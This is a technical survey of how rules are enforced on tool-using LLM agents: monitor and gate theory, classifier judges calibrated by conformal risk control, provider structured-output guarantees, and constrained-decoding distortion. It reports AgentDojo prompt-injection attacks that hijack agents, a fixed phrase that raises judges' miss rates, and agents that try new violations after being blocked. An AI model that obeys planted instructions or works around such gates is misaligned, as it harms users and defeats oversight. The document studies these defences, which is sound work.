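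Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), require a monitor to be sound, meaning that the behaviour it lets through always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of behaviour that already obeys the rule. A gate that blocks every payment is sound for "never pay twice" but not transparent, because it also blocks the first payment.

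A monitor that can only accept an action or halt the program can provably stop every violation and leave compliant runs unchanged for exactly the safety properties that meet two modest conditions. A program must be able to check the rule on any finite run, and doing nothing must count as compliant.

A monitor that can hold actions back can enforce some rules outside this class. Ligatti and colleagues model such a monitor as an edit automaton, which can suppress the program's actions and insert its own. To enforce "every payment is eventually confirmed", the automaton intercepts a payment and lets the program continue as if the payment had gone through. When the program issues the confirmation, the automaton releases both actions in order. If the confirmation never comes, no payment leaves the system. The actions visible from outside therefore obey the rule at every moment. Databases similarly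 keep the steps of a transaction private until it is complete.

An automaton that holds actions back until they are safe to release can enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An endless run obeys such a rule if and only if there are infinitely many moments at which everything done so far is in order. The automaton releases its held actions at those moments. The payment rule qualifies if one confirmation covers all earlier payments, but not if every payment needs its own confirmation and payments can overlap. In that case, the program could make a second payment before confirming the first, a third before confirming the second, and so on. Each payment would eventually be confirmed, but at least one would always be outstanding, so the automaton could never safely release the held actions.

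In practice, a monitor also can't hold back an action while waiting for a result that depends on it. For example, it can't hold back an email until a reply arrives, because the recipient must get the email before replying. It can hold back a payment until the user approves it, but not until the payee issues a receipt, because the payee won't issue one before the money arrives.

### Gates before irreversible actions

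Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this theory to agents that call tools. The paper is a single-author preprint that mostly combines classical results, as Ray acknowledges. Its running example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three rules:

- never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list;
- never transfer more than a fixed amount to one recipient in a day;
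- send nothing after the user has revoked access.

Ray's gate receives the action that the agent now proposes, along with the actions that have already taken effect. Before the proposed action takes effect, the gate must allow it, block it or substitute another, and it can't undo anything afterwards. A blocked action counts as having no effect. The gate is sound if the actions that take effect never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it lets every action of a compliant sequence through unchanged and on time.

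By his first theorem, a gate can be sound and transparent for a rule if and only if the rule is a safety property, the rule permits at least one sequence of actions, and the gate's program can recognise when a sequence is still acceptable. He proves one direction by constructing a gate that tracks the state of the rule and blocks exactly the actions that would break it.

A transparent gate can't enforce a rule that something must eventually happen. Suppose a rule requires an agent to confirm every payment, and the agent makes a payment but never confirms it. At each step, the actions so far are also the beginning of some compliant sequence in which the confirmation comes later. A transparent gate has to allow every step of a compliant sequence, so it allows every step of the noncompliant one too.

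An edit automaton avoids this problem by delaying the payment, which Ray's gate can't do. The gate is therefore strictly weaker, and Ray uses the payment rule to show the difference. Letting the gate substitute actions doesn't help. If it replaces the payment with something different, it is no longer transparent, and if it substitutes an equivalent payment, the original problem returns. Ray also shows that making the gate's decisions random doesn't let it enforce more rules.

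Ray also considers whether a developer can check a rule set before using it. The simplest check is whether the rules could ever block anything, since a rule set that never blocks probably contains a mistake. No program can perform this check in every case if the rule language includes two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero. With these counters, a rule set can simulate any computer program, one instruction per action. Ray constructs rules that block an action exactly when the simulated program halts, and no algorithm can determine in general whether a program halts. A gate could still enforce those rules, since it only has to follow them one step at a time.

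The check becomes possible again if counters can only go up and the rules compare them only with fixed numbers. With a limit of 500, for example, all totals above 500 are equivalent, so the checker has finitely many cases to consider. It also needs to examine only one recipient, because the others behave the same way. The problem is then in PSPACE, so the memory required grows at most polynomially with the size of the rules, although the running time may still be very long.

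This smaller language covers the transfer limit and the revocation rule in Ray's example, rate limits, and "log in before access". Ray handles a daily limit by giving each combination of recipient and day its own counter, so no counter has to reset at midnight. This requires a trusted clock to attach the date to each transfer.

### Rules that need a classifier

The theorem assumes that the gate receives correct answers to questions about each action. This assumption is reasonable for "is the total above 500?" but not for "does this email contain personal data?", where a model has to judge the text. Suppose a classifier gives each email a risk score and the gate blocks emails that score above a threshold. The gate can allow a violation (a miss) or block a compliant email (a false block). Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks.

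The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, implies that each miss rate has a lowest achievable false-block rate. Plotting these two rates against each other gives a trade-off curve that no rule using the same information can beat, however many classifiers it combines. More information can lower the curve but never raises it.

Ray shows the value of knowing where an instruction came from, using 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, one call followed an instruction from the user, and the other followed an instruction in text returned by a tool, which has no authority to give instructions. A judge that saw only the calls could do no better than guess which one was unauthorised. When the source was included, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised call the higher risk score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 pairs and gave both calls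 the same score in the rest.

The chance of a miss also grows over a long task. If the gate misses 1% of violations and the agent attempts a violation at each of 20 steps, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, assuming the misses are independent.

A developer can use conformal risk control to get a statistical guarantee even with a fallible classifier. The developer collects *n* examples of violations, has the classifier score them and chooses a target δ for the share of tasks in which any violation gets through. For tasks of *H* steps, the filter blocks anything that scores at or above a threshold equal to the *k*-th lowest of the *n* scores, where *k* is (*n* + 1)δ/*H* rounded down. With 99 examples, single-step tasks and a target of 5%, *k* is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score.

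The share of unsafe tasks is then at most δ on average over possible calibration samples, provided that the violations in deployment resemble those in the sample. The certificate does not limit false blocks. If *k* rounds down to zero, the method blocks everything, which still satisfies the certificate. When δ is 5%, this happens with fewer than 19 examples for single-step tasks and fewer than 399 for 20-step tasks. A developer with examples of whole tasks can calibrate on those instead and avoid dividing by *H*.

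Ray tested 23 models as judges on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions try to hijack an agent. Half of its 35 attack goals were available for calibration in each split, and at a target of 5% all 23 gates blocked everything. At a target of 10%, a gate using Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of compliant requests. These figures probably overstate how many compliant requests a real gate would block, because the judges saw each request without its context and some attack goals look harmless on their own.

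### When blocking changes what the agent does next

The trade-off curve assumes that the gate's decisions do not affect later proposals, but a real agent reacts to being blocked. Ray describes two agents that behave identically without a gate. After a block, one stops and the other tries a new violation, so a safe gate has to intervene more often with the second. A developer can't tell the two apart from records of ungated runs, however accurately they have measured the classifier. In a small mathematical model of an agent that retries, a gate that remembered its earlier decisions kept the risk to 5% while wrongly blocking an average of 0.55 proposals per task. Gates with a fixed threshold had to wrongly block 1.14 per task for the same risk.

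He then ran a 7B agent through 949 AgentDojo tasks with attacks, once without a gate and once with each of two gates.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7B judge, high threshold | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3B judge, lower threshold | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The stricter gate stopped most attacks by blocking most calls. On the office tasks, which make up 560 of the 949 tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the stricter gate reduced the completion rate from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lighter gate had no statistically significant effect on attacks.

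Ray repeated 389 of the tasks and compared the outcomes one by one. With the strict gate, 34 attacks that had succeeded without it failed, but five succeeded only with it. He takes those five as proof that blocking can push an agent into a different attack, but variation between runs could explain some or all of them. On the same 389 tasks, successful attacks without a gate fell from 45 in the first run to 38 in the second, while those with the strict gate rose from 4 to 9. The lighter gate prevented 29 attacks, but 22 others succeeded only with it.

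### Altered inputs

The certificate also assumes that nobody tampers with the classifier's input. Suppose an attacker can add a little text to that input without changing the action, and that this raises the chance of a miss by at most η at any step. Ray proves that the share of unsafe tasks is then at most δ + *H*η. A developer can restore the original target by calibrating each step to δ/*H* − η instead of δ/*H*, though this causes more false blocks. The stricter calibration requires a proven upper limit on η that is smaller than δ/*H*.

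His measurements suggest that this margin is often unavailable. With the threshold held at 0.5, adding one short, fixed phrase to the text raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. An increase that large would leave no room for tightening if the target were 5%. For the other three judges, including two Claude models from 2025, the change was within the statistical uncertainty. The test used only one phrase, so a determined attacker could probably do better. There are also broader impossibility results for filters that judge meaning. This kind of tampering doesn't affect the transfer limit or the revocation rule, because the gate checks them against amounts, recipients and its own records.

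## What do structured-output services promise, and when does the promise lapse?

Developers who use a commercial model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can send a JSON Schema with the request, and the provider enforces it on its own servers, so developers don't have to build a filter themselves. JSON Schema is a standard language for describing JSON data, with keywords such as `type`, `required` (the fields that must be present), `enum` (a list of allowed values) and `minimum`. The providers' guides are undated, but the code examples call GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all models from 2026.

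### Valid JSON and matching JSON

A reply is valid JSON if a parser can read it. It matches a schema if it also has the right fields, types and values. `{"winner": 7}` is valid JSON, but it fails a schema in which `winner` must be text. *Stay Within Your Bounds* found that an engine can produce valid JSON every time and still fail the schema.

OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes two settings with different guarantees. The older one, JSON mode, guarantees only that the reply will parse. JSON permits blank space before the first brace, so if the prompt doesn't ask for JSON, the model may write blank space until it reaches the token limit without breaking the rule. OpenAI's service therefore returns an error if the word "JSON" appears nowhere in the conversation.

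The newer setting, Structured Outputs, promises that the model will "always generate responses that adhere to your supplied JSON Schema". Anthropic's *Structured outputs* promises replies that always parse, with the right types and all the required fields, and tells developers they won't need to retry because of schema violations. Later, the same guide says only that replies will comply "in most cases". Google's *Structured outputs* also promises replies that follow the schema, but advises developers to validate the values in their own code.

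OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, published at the launch in 2024, reported that gpt-4o-2024-08-06 with the feature scored 100% on OpenAI's own tests of matching complex schemas, while the older gpt-4-0613 scored less than 40%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter, because OpenAI had also trained the newer model to understand complicated schemas.

For tool calls, OpenAI promises that the arguments will match the tool's schema if the developer puts `strict: true` in the tool's definition. Without that setting, OpenAI's tool calls are still valid JSON, because JSON mode is always on for them. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* makes the same promise about arguments and adds that the call will always name a real tool. In its example, a booking tool that needs a whole number of passengers receives `2` in strict mode, where the model might otherwise send `"two"`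 or `"2"`.

Strict mode doesn't make the model call a tool. To guarantee a call, Anthropic's *Define tools* recommends also setting `tool_choice` to `any`, which still lets the model choose which tool to call. Google presents structured outputs as a way to format the final reply and function calling as a separate feature, so its promise about replies may not cover tool calls.

### Replies that can break the schema

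The promise lapses when the model refuses a request for safety reasons, because a refusal is a message to the user, not data in the requested format. OpenAI returns it in a separate field called `refusal`, so a program can detect it. With Anthropic, the refusal takes precedence over the schema, and the service marks it with the stop reason `refusal`. The HTTP status code is still 200, which means success, so a program that checks only the status code will try to parse the refusal as the requested data. The schema itself can also trigger a refusal, for instance if it includes a field for the model's step-by-step reasoning.

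The promise also lapses when the reply reaches the token limit, because an ordinary token mask doesn't make the model finish within it. Both companies tell developers to check for this, and Anthropic suggests retrying with a higher limit. OpenAI's sample code for JSON mode also handles replies that end early because a content filter halts them or because the model writes a stop sequence the developer chose.

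All of these leave a sign in the response. Anthropic also documents an exception that leaves no sign. Its service doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of `enum` values, and a response with the wrong capitalisation still completes normally. In Anthropic's example, a schema allows "Conversation Topic 1", "Conversation Topic 2" and "Conversation topic 3", and the model may return "Conversation Topic 3", which is not on the list. A program that looks up this value will find nothing, so Anthropic recommends comparing such values case-insensitively. The exception also covers strict tool calls, although Anthropic promises without qualification in its guide to strict tool use that arguments will follow the schema.

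### Schemas the services won't accept

Each provider supports only part of JSON Schema, and the parts differ.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number ranges (`minimum`, `maximum`) | yes | no | yes |
| Array length (`minItems`, `maxItems`) | yes | only a minimum of 0 or 1 | yes |
| Text patterns (`pattern`) | yes | simple ones | not on its list |
| Optional fields | no, but a field may be null | up to 24 per request | yes |
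| Fields that the schema doesn't name | no | no | yes |
| Size limits | 5,000 fields, 10 levels of nesting, 1,000 `enum` values | 20 strict tools, 16 fields with alternative types, 180 seconds to compile | may reject "very large or deeply nested" schemas |

OpenAI also accepts schemas that refer to themselves, such as one for a page element that contains other page elements, but Anthropic doesn't. OpenAI's standard models support number ranges, patterns and array lengths, but its fine-tuned models don't.

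Anthropic's limits follow from how it enforces schemas. The service compiles all the schemas in a request into one grammar, and each optional field roughly doubles part of that grammar. Because schema features interact, a request can stay within every published limit and still fail with the message "Schema is too complex for compilation".

If a schema uses an unsupported keyword, OpenAI and Anthropic return an error before the model writes anything. This is inconvenient but safe, because the developer learns at once that the service won't enforce the rule.

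Most of the helpers in Anthropic's libraries remove an unsupported keyword, such as `minimum: 100`, from the schema, mention the limit in the field's description and send the rest. The mask then allows 50, and only the description discourages the model from writing it. Some helpers check the reply against the original schema and would catch the 50, but the developer would still have to retry. A developer can enforce a small range through the mask by listing the allowed values, as Anthropic does in an example that limits the number of passengers to whole numbers from 1 to 10.

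The libraries can also make a schema too narrow. A developer might declare a field as a dictionary, a set of names and values not known in advance. Anthropic's service allows only fields named in the schema, and a dictionary declaration names none, so the Python and TypeScript libraries send a schema that permits only the empty object `{}`. The model then returns `{}` whatever the source text contains. The Java and Ruby libraries raise an error instead. Anthropic's workaround is to declare the field as a list of pairs, each with a `key` and a `value`.

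### How well engines cover real schemas

*Generating Structured Outputs from Language Models* (2025) introduced JSONSchemaBench to measure how much of JSON Schema the engines support. It contains 9,558 schemas written for real software. About 5,800 are from public GitHub code, and others describe tool calls, settings for the Kubernetes server software and *Washington Post* articles. The researchers tested four open-source engines and the services of OpenAI and Google, using versions from late 2024.

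For each schema, they recorded whether the engine accepted it (declared coverage) and whether the output then passed an independent validator (empirical coverage). The compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage, and it estimates how far a developer can trust an engine that has accepted a schema. The open-source engines all ran Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, and wrote one output per schema. The table shows the results for the 1,240 GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields.

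| Engine | Accepted the schema | Output matched | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model alone) | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| Guidance | 60% | 41% | 69% |
| llama.cpp | 61% | 39% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 69% | 28% | 41% |
| Outlines | 47% | 3% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 9% | 9% | 100% |

On simple tool-call schemas the gaps were far smaller. The model alone matched 90% of those, and the open-source engines matched 93–96%.

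OpenAI's service accepted few of the hard schemas, but its output complied with those it did accept. On medium-size GitHub schemas, its compliance rate fell to 92%. The low figure for Outlines is mostly due to its slowness. The researchers stopped each engine after 40 seconds, and Outlines could take up to ten minutes on schemas with array lengths or `enum` lists.

A single matching output doesn't prove that the engine enforced the whole schema, because the prompt included the schema and the model may have followed it unaided. The researchers therefore ran a second test with the official JSON Schema Test Suite, which pairs small schemas with examples of valid and invalid data. They fed each example through the engine token by token, as if a model were writing it, and recorded whether the mask allowed it. The model can't affect the result of this test, which also separates two kinds of error.

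An engine is under-constrained if it accepts invalid data. In the terms of the first section, its checker is unsound. This happens when the engine ignores a keyword. Take a schema for a list of seats:

`{"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}, "uniqueItems": true}`

The keyword `uniqueItems` forbids repeated items in an array. An engine that ignores it accepts the seat assignments `["12A", "12A"]`, which give two passengers the same seat. In late 2024, none of the six engines supported this keyword.

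An engine is over-constrained if it rejects valid data, which makes its checker incomplete. This can happen when the engine reads a keyword too strictly. Take a schema for a single seat:

`{"type": "string", "pattern": "[0-9]{2}"}`

In JSON Schema, a pattern only has to match somewhere in the text, so "12A" is valid under a pattern that requires two digits in a row. An engine that applies the pattern to the whole text accepts "12" but rejects "12A", so the model has to leave out the letter.

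A developer can catch the duplicate seats, and the capitalisation errors covered by Anthropic's exception, by running an ordinary validator on the reply. The missing letter is harder to notice, because "12" also matches the schema and every validator will pass it. Validators will also pass the dictionary that always comes back as `{}`, at least if the developer's own type allows an empty dictionary.

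The engines made different trade-offs between these errors. The suite groups its tests into 45 categories, most covering one keyword or a few related ones, and the researchers used 43. XGrammar failed to compile a schema in only 3 categories but accepted invalid data in 38. Guidance accepted invalid data in only 1, but failed to compile in 25 and rejected valid data in 7. Outlines failed to compile in 42 and llama.cpp in 37. *Generating Structured Outputs from Language Models* treats XGrammar's leniency as a legitimate strategy if it is disclosed, since the model often gets the ignored keyword right anyway. But a developer who relies on the guarantee is better off with an error. The Guidance project also hosts the benchmark, which is a reason for some caution about Guidance's lead, although anyone can rerun the tests.

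These results are almost two years old. In 2024, the researchers listed text patterns, number ranges and array lengths as unsupported by OpenAI, but its current guide lists all three as supported. Google has since added number ranges and array lengths. OpenAI's 9% is therefore probably too low for today's service, but OpenAI still accepts only schemas that make every field required and forbid unnamed fields, so many schemas written for other software will need rewriting. The open-source engines have also developed, and most made few errors in the 2026 tests of parser-stack classification, though those tests used different material.

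### What a matching reply can still get wrong

A reply can still be wrong even if it is complete, the model hasn't refused, and a validator confirms that it matches the original schema. OpenAI warns about such mistakes, and Google tells developers to prepare for replies that follow the schema but are wrong in meaning.

Some of these mistakes break rules that connect several fields. A hotel booking might have the start date 2026-06-10 and the end date 2026-06-01. The reply still matches the schema, because both dates are well formed and the standard keywords can't compare them. The developer has to write that check in ordinary code. In an example from Anthropic, an invoice lists two widgets at $150 each and a $200 setup fee, which come to $500. The schema requires only that the total be a number, so $600 would also match. A program can calculate the total from the items and compare it with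 the one in the reply. If the two differ, the model may have misread something, or the invoice may include tax, which this schema has no field for.

A better schema sometimes makes the check unnecessary. OpenAI's *Function calling* gives the example of `toggle_light(on, off)`, which a model can call with both values true. A single field that must be either "on" or "off" prevents this. Similarly, a schema that takes a start date and a number of nights, rather than an end date, can't describe a stay that ends before it begins.

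Other mistakes are factual, such as a well-formed reservation number that belongs to another customer. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in values the application already knows. If the customer has selected an order from a menu, the tool can be `submit_refund()` with no arguments, and the developer's code supplies the order number. The model then can't name the wrong order, but a separate check is still needed to determine whether the customer is due a refund.

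The schema can also lead the model to invent facts. One of OpenAI's examples extracts a calendar event and requires a name, a date and participants. If the message mentions no event, the model still tries to fill the fields. OpenAI recommends prompting the model to return empty values in such cases. Allowing null in each field serves a similar purpose and makes missing information easier for a program to detect.

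Finally, the reply may leave something out. Google's example is a cookie recipe with nine ingredients, and its schema would accept a list of three or an empty list. In another of Anthropic's examples, a customer emails to ask for a demonstration "next Tuesday at 2pm". The schema has only a yes-or-no field for whether the customer wants one, so the time is lost even though every field is correct. A program can detect an omission from the reply alone only if the data contain some redundancy, as the invoice does. If the model skips the setup fee, the remaining items add up to $300 but the total is still $500.

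## How does masking change what the model prefers, and can this be undone?

Constrained decoding guarantees valid text, but it also changes the relative probabilities of valid texts. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *The Parser Already Knows* with a model that writes five-digit binary strings and picks every digit at random, so each of the 32 possible strings has a probability of 1/32. Their rule allows only 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1, which makes 17 valid strings.

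The model assigns equal probability to these 17 strings, so a faithful filter would give each one probability 1/17. This is the exact conditional distribution, which is the model's distribution over whole outputs, restricted to the valid ones and rescaled to sum to one.

Masking produces a different distribution. At the first step, either digit can lead to a valid string, so the mask allows both and each keeps its probability of 1/2. If the program picks 0, the mask forbids 1 at all four remaining steps, so the output is always 00000. If the program picks 1, the mask never forbids anything, and each of the sixteen strings that start with 1 has probability 1/2 × 1/16, or 1/32. The string 00000 therefore appears half the time instead of about 6%.

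The same thing can happen with ordinary words. Suppose a booking form accepts only Newcastle and Chicago as destinations, and the model gives New York a probability of 70%, Chicago 29% and Newcastle 1% (invented numbers). If the tokeniser splits both "New York" and "Newcastle" after "New", the mask allows "New" (probability 71%) and then forces "castle". Sampling therefore produces Newcastle 71% of the time, and greedy decoding always does. Sampling from the exact conditional distribution would produce Chicago 29 times out of 30.

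### Where the extra probability comes from

The distortion comes from the rescaling at each step. Call the total that the engine divides by the allowed mass, and write *a*₁ for its value at the first step, *a*₂ at the second, and so on. Over a whole output *x*, these divisions multiply:

- with masking, a valid output *x* has probability *p*(*x*) / (*a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₙ);
- under the exact conditional distribution, it has probability *p*(*x*) / *Z*, where *Z* is the surviving mass.

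| String | Model's probability | Allowed masses along its path | Their product | With masking | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/17 |
| 10110, or any other string starting with 1 | 1/32 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 |

Dividing by *Z* leaves the ratios between valid outputs unchanged, because *Z* is the same for every output (17/32 here). Masking divides by the product of allowed masses, which differs from path to path. This product is smallest on paths where the model put most of its probability on forbidden tokens, so masking boosts those outputs the most. No allowed mass exceeds 1, so masking never makes a valid output, including a correct one, less probable. The strings that start with 1 each keep their original probability of 1/32, but they don't get their share of the probability that the invalid strings lose.

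### Future validity

To undo the distortion, the decoder would have to weight each token by the chance that things still end well after it. The future validity of a prefix, written *F*, is the probability that the unfiltered model, continuing from that prefix, ends in a valid output. The corrected probability of a token *t* after a prefix *x* is

*p*(*t* after *x*) × *F*(*x* followed by *t*) / *F*(*x*).

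If we multiply these over a whole output, each *F* in a numerator cancels the same *F* in the next denominator, leaving only the last numerator and the first denominator. The last numerator is 1 because the finished output is valid, and the first denominator is *Z*, the future validity of the empty prefix. The result is *p*(*x*)/*Z*, as required.

In the binary example, every continuation of 1 is valid, so *F*(1) is 1. After 0, the model has to pick 0 four more times, so *F*(0) is 1/16. Multiplying each first digit's probability of 1/2 by its *F* value gives 1/32 for 0 and 16/32 for 1, which rescale to 1/17 and 16/17. The later steps need no correction. For the booking form, "New" has a future validity of 1/71.

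*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave the first clear statement of this problem. It points out that ordinary masking treats every nonzero future validity as 1. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that a masked step is exact if and only if all the allowed tokens have the same future validity. Masking is therefore fairly harmless for a loose format that the model nearly always follows. It does more damage when some allowed tokens are much more likely than others to lead to a valid output.

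### Why nobody computes it exactly

Computing the future validity of a prefix requires adding up the probabilities of all its valid continuations. There are far too many to list, and there is no shortcut for summing them with a neural network, because each next-token probability can depend on every earlier token.

Even without a neural network, the grammar can make future validity hard to compute. Nie and colleagues prove this with a model that picks each symbol uniformly at random. For strings of length *n* over *s* symbols, the future validity of a first symbol is the number of valid strings that start with it, divided by *s*ⁿ⁻¹. Multiplying each first symbol's future validity by *s*ⁿ⁻¹ and adding the results gives the number of valid strings of length *n*. Computing future validity is therefore at least as hard as counting the strings of a given length in a context-free grammar. That problem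 is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any of them.

This kind of counting is easy for rules that a finite automaton can express, but the sources disagree about whether that makes the problem tractable. Nie and colleagues list these regular rules among the tractable cases. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, argue that exact sampling stays hard even then, because a language model doesn't output the total probability of its future continuations. Parys and colleagues seem to be right about ordinary language models. When Nie and colleagues computed exact values for a real model, they used JSON languages with at most 2,000 valid strings, few enough to cover every branch. Dang and Ermon's exact method for diffusion models avoids the difficulty because those models predict the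 blanks separately at each step.

Nie and colleagues also explain that speculative decoding, which many serving systems combine with masks, does not make constrained output faithful to the model, although developers might assume it does. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens, the large model checks them all at once, and an accept-or-reject rule ensures that the output exactly follows a target distribution. That target is normally the large model's own distribution, but in a constrained system it is the masked one. Sampling would be exact if the system instead supplied the probabilities weighted by future validity.

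They checked the proof on 33 combinations of models and rules by measuring total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In every case, the samples were within 0.007 of the masked distribution.

### How large the distortion gets

On the same scale, the distance between masking and the exact distribution in the binary example is 0.44. With Qwen3-8B and small JSON languages of 3 to 24 valid strings, Nie and colleagues measured distances from 0.17 to 0.68. For strings of balanced brackets, the distance was 0.996, so the two distributions had almost nothing in common. In this extreme case, the model without a mask wrote a valid string only about once in ten million attempts. Such a small surviving mass suggests that the filter, rather than the model, determines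 the output.

A toy model on the same bracket language gave a distance of 0.42. Masked strings averaged 5.9 symbols, against 2.8 under the exact distribution, because the mask doesn't account for how rarely the model would close another bracket after opening it.

Park and colleagues found that masking can also make a model worse at following instructions. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string that ends with a 1, which it produced about 90% of the time without masking. When they masked its output with the five-digit rule, only 30% of the strings ended with a 1. The model gave 0 and 1 roughly equal probability as the first digit, and the rule forced every string that began with 0 to become 00000.

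One repair is to estimate future validity by looking a short way ahead. Nie and colleagues tested a one-step version, which adds up the probabilities of the tokens that would be allowed next. In the binary example, this gives 0 a weight of 1/2 instead of 1/16, which lowers the probability of 00000 from 1/2 to 1/3. For the toy bracket model, a version that reuses the current step's probabilities cut the distance from 0.418 to 0.359 with almost no extra computation, but it made results slightly worse on three JSON schemas. Generating eight complete continuations for every candidate token cut the distance for brackets to 0.018, but this took about 86 extra runs of the model per token.

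Their error bound helps explain why rough estimates are often not enough. If every estimate is within δ of the truth and the average future validity of the allowed tokens is *m*, the total variation distance at that step is at most δ/(*m* − δ). With δ at 0.01, the bound is about 2% when *m* is 0.5 but 100% when *m* is 0.02, which guarantees nothing because total variation distance can't exceed 100%.

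### Rejection sampling

The simplest exact remedy is rejection sampling, which removes the mask and discards finished outputs that fail the check. Each valid output then appears with probability *p*(*x*)/*Z*, because sampling uses the model's original probabilities. Getting one valid output takes 1/*Z* draws on average, which is 32/17, or about 1.9, in the binary example and about ten million for Qwen3-8B with the brackets.

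Two methods avoid repeated mistakes by remembering what earlier samples revealed about the rule.

ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures), which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the mask and improves its estimates of future validity as it goes:

1. Every prefix that can still become valid starts with an estimate of 1, so the first sample is ordinary masked decoding.
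2. After each sample, the algorithm walks back along the path from the end. It replaces the estimate for each prefix with the sum, over all next tokens, of the token's probability times the estimate for the longer prefix. Forbidden tokens count as zero.
3. The next sample uses the new estimates as weights.

If the first sample in the binary example is 00000, the estimates become 1/2 for the prefix 0000, 1/4 for 000, 1/8 for 00 and 1/16 for 0, and every later sample follows the exact distribution. If the first sample starts with 1, the estimates for prefixes starting with 0 don't change, so the second sample comes from the same distorted distribution as the first.

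Park and colleagues prove that the estimates never fall below the true values and converge to them as the number of samples grows. Convergence can be very slow. In their tests of Mistral-7B on 36 problems, the distribution had barely improved on some problems after 2,000 samples each. Sampling also takes longer with larger grammars. On a full SQL grammar, Özgü and colleagues needed about 84 minutes for a single sample.

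Constrained adaptive rejection sampling (CARS), from Parys and colleagues, goes back to discarding texts that fail the check. It keeps a tree of prefixes already found to be invalid and subtracts their probability from future draws. The model otherwise generates without a mask. When CARS checks a text, it records every forbidden next token at each position in the valid part, including tokens the model didn't choose.

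If the first draw in the binary example is 01101, the algorithm discards it and removes all eight strings that start with 01, because none of them is valid. The next draw comes from the remaining 24 strings, so its chance of being valid rises from 17/32 to 17/24. If the first draw is 00000 instead, the output is valid, and the algorithm also removes every string that starts with one of the four invalid prefixes branching off its path (01, 001, 0001 and 00001). Every later draw is then valid.

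Unlike ASAp, this method is exact from the first output it releases, because it removes only invalid texts and the valid ones keep their proportions. It also stays exact if the checker skips some positions that would take too long to check, and a developer can stop updating the tree once new draws remove little. However, a draw may still fail.

In tests by Parys and colleagues, CARS needed 440 draws to produce 100 valid XML files for testing software, while ordinary rejection sampling failed to produce 100 in 2,000 draws. To produce 100 new molecules in a chemical notation, CARS needed 183 draws on average, compared with 793 for rejection sampling. In a test on program synthesis, a single query to the grammar ruled out 128,255 of the 128,256 possible first tokens.

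Learning from failed draws works badly when the invalid texts have little in common. If a rule requires a particular token at position 20, each failed draw exposes the mistake after only one of countless 19-token beginnings, so ruling it out removes almost no probability. On one SQL testing task, none of the exact methods produced 100 valid files within 2,000 draws with the Qwen models.

### Many drafts at once

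Sequential Monte Carlo keeps the mask and corrects its effect by writing several drafts (particles) in parallel. At each step, the program extends every draft by one token and multiplies the draft's weight by the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens before masking. It then picks a new set of drafts at random, in proportion to their weights. A draft gets a low weight if the model gave little probability to the allowed tokens, so it tends to be dropped and replaced by copies of other drafts.

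With a large number of drafts in the binary example, half start with 0. At the second step, the drafts that start with 0 have an allowed mass of only 1/2, so their share falls to 1/3. The same factor at the next three steps reduces it to 1/5, 1/9 and finally 1/17, which is the correct value. With only four drafts, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all of them start with 0, and reweighting can't restore strings that no draft contains. The method is the same as masking when there is a single draft and becomes exact only in the limit of many drafts, and the computation it needs grows with their number.

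Adaptive weighted rejection sampling, which Lipkin and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a way to do this when the checker is slow. The program draws tokens from the model and tests them one at a time until one passes, rather than testing the whole vocabulary. It uses the rejections to estimate the allowed mass, which becomes the draft's weight. Like other forms of sequential Monte Carlo, the method doesn't show how many drafts are enough.

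Better guesses at each step, called proposals, reduce the number of drafts needed. Dang and colleagues build proposals using a hidden Markov model, a much simpler sequence model in which each token depends only on a hidden state that changes from step to step. They train it to imitate the language model. If the rule is a finite automaton, a program can then compute future validity exactly for the simpler model by working backwards from the end. They sample drafts from a mixture of the two models' predictions and use the weights to correct for errors in the imitation.

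Dang and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on function calls in JSON. With 16 drafts, 69.7% of calls were correct with ordinary masks and 71.6% with the new proposals. Part of the gap comes from the length limit, since 4.6% of the outputs with ordinary masks didn't satisfy the rule in time. They also tried a budget mask without a hidden Markov model. On SQL queries with eight drafts, accuracy was 67.2% with ordinary masks, 69.0% with the budget mask and 69.1% with the full method. The hidden Markov model added almost nothing there, although it made each token take three to ten times as long in their timing tests. With one draft, it lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 56.2%, because the weights can't correct anything when there is only one draft.

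### Revising a finished output

Markov chain methods start with a valid output and revise it repeatedly. In a simple version, the program generates a new masked output as a candidate and compares the product of allowed masses for the candidate with that for the current text. If the candidate's product is larger, the program replaces the current text with the candidate. Otherwise, it does so with probability equal to the candidate's product divided by the current text's product.

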